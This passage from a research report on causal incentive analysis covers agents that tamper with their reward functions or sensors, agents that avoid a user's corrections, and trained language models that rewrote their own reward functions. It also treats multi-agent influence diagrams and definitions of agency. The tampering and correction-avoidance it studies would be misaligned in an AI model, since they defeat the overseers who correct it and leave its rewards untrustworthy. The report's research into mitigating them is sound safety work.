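| current-RF, ignoring changes | the one in force now | neither avoids the user nor flips the values, and collects diamonds |
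| direct learning | the intended one, which it has to infer | goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| counterfactual reward function | the one that a fixed, safe policy would have led to | predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

For the standard agent, a causal path runs from its actions through the $\Theta$ values to its reward. A goal area with one rock and one diamond is worth 0 to the designers, but 2 to an agent that has set both values to 1. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves more generally that if one action always produces the maximum observed reward and honest work earns less on average, an optimal agent takes that action every time.

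Current-RF optimisation removes the direct path by having the agent at time $k$ maximise $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so later changes to $\Theta$ no longer affect how it scores a given future. Those changes can still affect what the agent does later. For example, the agent might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then have to push them out again.

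An agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids the user, because it foresees that being corrected would make it stop collecting rocks, which is a loss by its current reward function. Its diagram must include several agents because its later selves may have different objectives. An agent that ignores the changes plans as if it will keep its current objective, so it has no reason to go around the user, who is on its direct route to the rocks.

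The result for the agent that plans for changes depends on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- It is uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.
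- It is state-based, so it scores states of the world and not later versions of itself. If it gave points for having a particular reward function tomorrow, the agent would have a direct reason to install that function.

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because it plans as though it will never see a later reward function. Based partly on the interruption results, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may ignore changes naturally, while some versions of Sarsa may plan for them. Designers might still prefer an agent that plans for changes if protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to correct it.

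### Current or latent variables

Current-RF optimisation works because the agent can't influence a reward function that is already in place, but objectives can conflict over time. According to the 2021 review, the method also gives the agent no incentive to learn. In the gridworld, the agent that ignores changes would have kept collecting rocks if the user had stood somewhere else.

Direct learning avoids this by making the reward depend on a latent variable, the user's actual intentions, which the agent cannot observe or change. The agent goes to the user because information about those intentions is valuable. This is usually what a designer wants, but the same incentive might also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

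A direct learner also needs assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects their intentions. It cannot learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify it. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may treat a good correction as uninformative.

The counterfactual agent is also uninfluenceable, but it doesn't need these assumptions. It can learn from experience how the user updates the reward function, then work out what the user would have done if the agent had followed the safe policy. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. Both kinds of uninfluenceable learning can also take a lot of computation.

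Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which an agent learns what the user wants but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If that process goes wrong, the user can replace it, and the agent has no incentive to resist.

### Tampering with the inputs

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still feed it false information. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proved that an agent that judges the future by its current utility function will not modify that function. But the proof does not rule out a chess-playing agent that alters the chessboard program to get a high reward without winning.

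In another version of rocks and diamonds, the agent observes only four tiles near it, and its reward is computed from the same view. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting a special tile, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fakes and walking to the goal area. The reward function never changes, so current-RF optimisation doesn't help.

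Belief-based rewards, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. The agent already needs a model that predicts what it will see next. In this gridworld, adding a fifth fake clears the lens, so an accurate model has to track the real diamonds even while fakes hide them. If the reward depends on those beliefs, the agent gains nothing by covering its lens.

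The agent could then also tamper with its predictive model. Suppose the current model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models. An agent that plans as though its current model will stay in use has no incentive to change it. The reward function must still interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

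All these designs address tampering, but an agent that never tampers can still pursue a bad reward. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good one. They also set aside goals that arise inside a trained model and differ from the reward used to train it. Later work would have to turn the designs into practical, scalable algorithms.

### Evidence from trained systems

Language models can learn to tamper, at least when their training leads them towards it. Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. It is unclear whether it would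 happen under more natural conditions. MONA is the nearest thing to a large-scale trial of a causal remedy. Its test-writing experiment, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, resembles tampering with a reward function because the model's own tests determine its later reward. Those episodes had only two steps, though. Farquhar and colleagues studied sensor tampering over longer episodes in a toy gridworld, where an ordinary agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice and the MONA agent did not. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because it may reduce performance and the risks it addresses were still limited.

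*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical version of current-RF optimisation. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without, and scores both by the agent's current estimates of reward. If the experience would lower the score, the agent discards it. In four gridworlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and three simulated robot tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. None of the tests involved language models. The method needs initial data free of tampering, and it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In one gridworld, a bucket made every tile look like a watered tomato, and the method worked only with a model of the world that the bucket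 could not distort. Freezing the initial reward model instead worked as well as the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where that model contained errors.

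## Games between agents and the definition of an agent

An agent's incentives often depend on what other agents will do, but a diagram with one decision-maker has to treat everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. A multi-agent CID (MACID) gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. Koller and Milch developed multi-agent influence diagrams by 2003 as an efficient way to represent and solve games. The multi-agent part of the 2021 review is based on *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021), which connected these diagrams to game trees, the more familiar representation.

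### A store and its customer

Everitt and colleagues compare the two representations using an example in which a store knows its stock level and charges either full or half price. A customer sees the price and decides whether to buy, knowing how much they want the product but not how much the store has in stock.

A game tree branches on each variable in turn. Two stock levels, two kinds of customer, two prices and two responses give 16 endings, and every further yes-or-no variable doubles that number. The tree also needs information sets, which group together the points that a player can't tell apart. The MACID has only six nodes: stock, keenness, price, purchase and a utility for each side. Its missing arrows show that keenness affects the store's profit only through the purchase, and that stock affects the customer only through the price. To see this in the tree, a reader would have to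 compare payoffs across branches. Trees are better for lopsided games, where one move ends play and another leads to many more moves.

Some illustrative numbers show why the difference matters. A sale earns the store 10 at full price and 5 at half price, and an unsold item costs it 2 if it is overstocked. With probability 0.6 the customer is keen and values the product at 12. Other customers value it at 6. Everyone gains by buying at half price, but at full price a keen customer gains 2 and any other customer would lose 4. The store's expected earnings are then:

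| Customer's policy | Full price, overstocked | Full price, normal stock | Half price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| buys at half price, and at full price if keen | 5.2 | 6 | 5 |
| buys only at half price | −2 | 0 | 5 |

Under the first policy the store charges full price, and the customer's expected utility is 1.2. The customer would do better by threatening to buy only at half price. If the store believes the threat, it charges half price and the customer's expected utility rises to 4.6. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. The store would lose by charging full price, and the threat doesn't lower the customer's utility because they never have to carry it out.

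The threat isn't credible, though, because a keen customer who faced the full price would buy. Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means the policies must form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is a part of the game that can be solved separately. In a tree, it is a branch that doesn't split any information set. The customer's information sets all span the overstocked and normal branches, so the only subgame is the whole tree, and subgame perfection doesn't rule out the threat.

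In a MACID, a subgame has to include every variable whose mechanism could affect the best decision rule inside it. To test whether a variable V matters to agent $i$'s decision D, one gives V an extra parent $\hat{V}$ and checks whether

$$\hat{V} \not\perp \mathbf{U}^i \cap \mathbf{Desc}_D \mid \mathbf{Fa}_D,$$

that is, whether $\hat{V}$ is d-connected to the agent's utility nodes downstream of D, given D and its parents. The subgame must also include every node on a directed path between two of its members.

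The customer already sees the price, so the store's pricing rule could matter to the customer only through what the price reveals about stock, which doesn't affect the customer's utility. The purchase and the customer's utility therefore form a subgame, which can be solved for each price and level of keenness. A keen customer buys at full price, which rules out the threat. Knowing this, the store charges full price.

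This works only because there is no arrow from stock to the customer's utility. In another of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a company wants to hire hard-working people but can see only whether an applicant went to university. What the company can infer from a degree depends on which workers choose to get one, and that choice depends on whom the company hires. Neither decision can be solved before the other, so the game has no smaller subgames.

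The MACID's advantage is also narrower than the store example might suggest, because a game theorist using the tree could reject the threat with a different standard, trembling-hand perfection. This standard requires policies to remain optimal when other players occasionally make mistakes. If the store sometimes charged full price by accident, a keen customer would lose by carrying out the threat. Hammond and colleagues proved that the standard gives the same answers in both representations. In their example of two rival security agencies, mutual restraint and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria, but the standard rules out mutual restraint.

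### Agents that cannot coordinate with themselves

A commenter on the review asked whether every such game has a subgame perfect equilibrium. The reply was that it does if agents can use mixed policies, in which an agent picks a complete plan at random before the game starts. With behavioural policies, in which an agent randomises separately at each decision, an equilibrium is guaranteed only if agents have "sufficient recall". An agent has sufficient recall if its own decision rules don't depend on one another in a circle, so it can work them out one at a time.

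Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, corrected the first half of that answer. In one game, an agent makes two choices and can't see the first when it makes the second. It gets −2 if the choices differ, and an opponent tries to guess them, so the agent has to keep its choices the same but unpredictable. Tossing a separate coin for each choice produces mismatches, and the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. The agent can solve the problem by tossing one coin in advance to settle both choices.

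But the shared coin also correlates two choices that the diagram treats as independent. Hammond and colleagues added two more players, one of whom sees a signal whose meaning now depends on what the other did. That player would have to interpret the signal in opposite ways in two subgames that it can't tell apart. The extended game therefore has no subgame perfect equilibrium, even with mixed policies, although one always exists in games with sufficient recall.

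### Changing a game before or after the players choose

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* also covers interventions, whose effects depend on whether the players learn of them before settling on their policies. If someone secretly forces a lazy worker to go to university, the company will apply its usual hiring rule to the degree. But if the company knows that a lottery decides who goes, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work, so the company will change its rule and, in the paper's example, offer everyone a job.

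A mechanised game represents both cases by adding a mechanism node for every variable. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, and any other variable's mechanism is the set of probabilities for its values given its parents. Arrows between mechanisms show what each agent takes into account when choosing its rule. The secret intervention changes the worker's decision but no decision rules. The lottery replaces the worker's decision rule, and this affects the company's rule through the arrow connecting them.

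Hammond and colleagues applied this to a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Their model has two firms, a £38 cost of switching for most customers, and 28% of customers who never switch. Before the ban, new customers pay £206 and renewing customers £244. After it, one firm charges all its customers £288 and the other charges £250, because exploiting customers who stay is more profitable than competing for those who might leave. The average customer's gain from having insurance falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes switching costs, the gain rises to £72. The researchers stress that the model is highly simplified, but it shows how firms might react in ways that an analysis that held their policies fixed would miss.

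The same paper named multi-agent incentives as the priority for future work and explained why the single-agent definitions don't carry over easily. A lone agent never loses by learning something, because it can ignore what it learns, but an agent in a game can lose if others know that it will be better informed.

In the store example, suppose the customer can't tell how keen they are until after buying. On average they value the product at 9.6, so they would refuse to pay 10, and this time the refusal is credible. The store charges half price, and the customer's expected utility is 4.6. Finding out beforehand how keen they are would reduce it to 1.2, so the value of that information is −3.4. An incentive may also be present in one equilibrium of a game and absent in another, so a definition has to specify which equilibria count.

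No general theory of multi-agent incentives seems to have followed, though work on the underlying models has progressed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a sound and complete characterisation of interventions in these models, and *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (2024) uses interventions made before the players choose their policies to guide human-AI interaction towards outcomes people want. But Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, still found little research on causality in strategic settings. When Farquhar and colleagues analysed MONA that year, they applied the old single-decision test to one action at a time.

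### What makes something an agent

Anyone drawing one of these diagrams must first choose which variables to label as decisions and which as utilities. The 2021 review called for a clearer account of what those labels mean. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm is an agent in this sense because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

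The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By heading right, the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

To find the agent, an experimenter changes the mechanisms and gives the mouse time to learn. The mouse starts going left if the cheese is usually on the left, and changes direction if the ice usually carries it the wrong way, so its decision rule depends on both. To separate ends from means, the experimenter then makes finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Finding cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so the mouse must care about it for its own sake, which makes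 it the utility node. Finally, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse now ignores the location of the cheese too, it had been changing direction because of what its choice could achieve, and the choice is a decision node.

By this definition, the thermostat used earlier in this report as a simple agent is not an agent by itself, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers does qualify, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy is usually frozen after training, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent and generally not the policy it produces. Humans qualify easily, partly because they can adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed.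 A trained language model that revises its plans when told the same thing would seem to qualify for the same reason.

### How much the test requires

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its parents. Every agent must learn of each change, respond optimally however strange the resulting world, and break ties consistently. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their effects. Each agent's decisions and utilities must also be connected in the diagram, because otherwise experiments could not reveal whether they belong to one agent or several.

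Measuring a decision rule requires observing many rounds after learning has settled, and strictly speaking infinitely many. This is most feasible in software simulations. For other systems, the procedure is more useful as a thought experiment in which a modeller must justify each label. Under weaker assumptions, it still identifies the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

An agent also needs some knowledge of cause and effect to adapt in this way. According to Causal Incentives, the working group behind much of this research, a 2024 theorem by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt shows that a causal model is necessary for robust generalisation under distributional shifts, meaning changes in the agent's environment. If so, a system that passed the adaptation test across a wide enough range of changes would need to have learned something like the causal diagram the researchers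 draw for it. This gives some support to using causal diagrams to describe capable agents, but less to using them for systems that adapt to only a few changes or adapt badly.

The group has also used causal models to define deception and to distinguish decision theories. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome and relates the definition to behaviour that researchers can look for in language models. Its graphical test for intention is the same as the test for an instrumental control incentive.

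### When the diagram hides the adaptation

Kenton and colleagues' test exposed a problem with one of the programme's own examples, the recommender that *Agent Incentives* proposed to reward for predicted clicks. The model that predicts clicks is commonly trained on past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended posts, the click data would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how its posts influence people, which on this account is a sign that it is trying to influence them.

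The original diagram doesn't show this, because it looks the same however the designers obtained the model. Kenton and colleagues thought the earlier paper probably assumed a safer procedure. Still, they concluded that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", and listed the work on interruption, fairness and path-specific objectives among the applications affected. They propose trusting the tests only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases. It looks doubtful for any system whose objective comes from data that the system helped to produce.

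The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised another objection in 2019, about actor-critic learning, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one action brings a reward of 3 and another brings 7. The critic learns to predict these rewards, so the actor takes the second action. If the rewards swap, the critic updates its predictions and the actor switches to the first. The system as a whole pursues reward, even though the critic's only objective is to predict accurately and the actor's is to get a high prediction.

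Christiano pointed out that one could reasonably draw this system with the critic as the only agent. The instrumental control test then shows no incentive to influence the world or the reward, which is plainly wrong. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies two agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. They also drew a coarser diagram with one agent that maximises reward, for which the test gives the expected answer. Carey found a similar ambiguity in Q-learning in his thesis.

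Kenton and colleagues didn't justify using the coarser diagram, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond do in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They treat a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which the group acts rationally towards a single goal, faithfully preserves the causal relationships of the detailed model. The actor and critic together meet this standard. They also use it to measure how far different voting rules make voters behave like a single agent. More broadly, they are concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has. Other recent attempts to define agents, including one that Everitt and others published in 2025, don't formally cover groups.

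Jørgensen and colleagues also had to exclude a trivial kind of agency. If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, any behaviour maximises it, so even the rock in the pipe would count as an agent. They therefore require an agent's behaviour to vary with its circumstances.

Jørgensen and colleagues also dropped utility nodes and instead defined a utility as a function of the ordinary variables in the diagram. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utility nodes would be related by logic, not by cause and effect, so changing one from outside without changing the other would make no sense. Dropping the nodes helps to answer the 2021 review's question about what utility nodes stand for, and Hammond co-wrote both papers.
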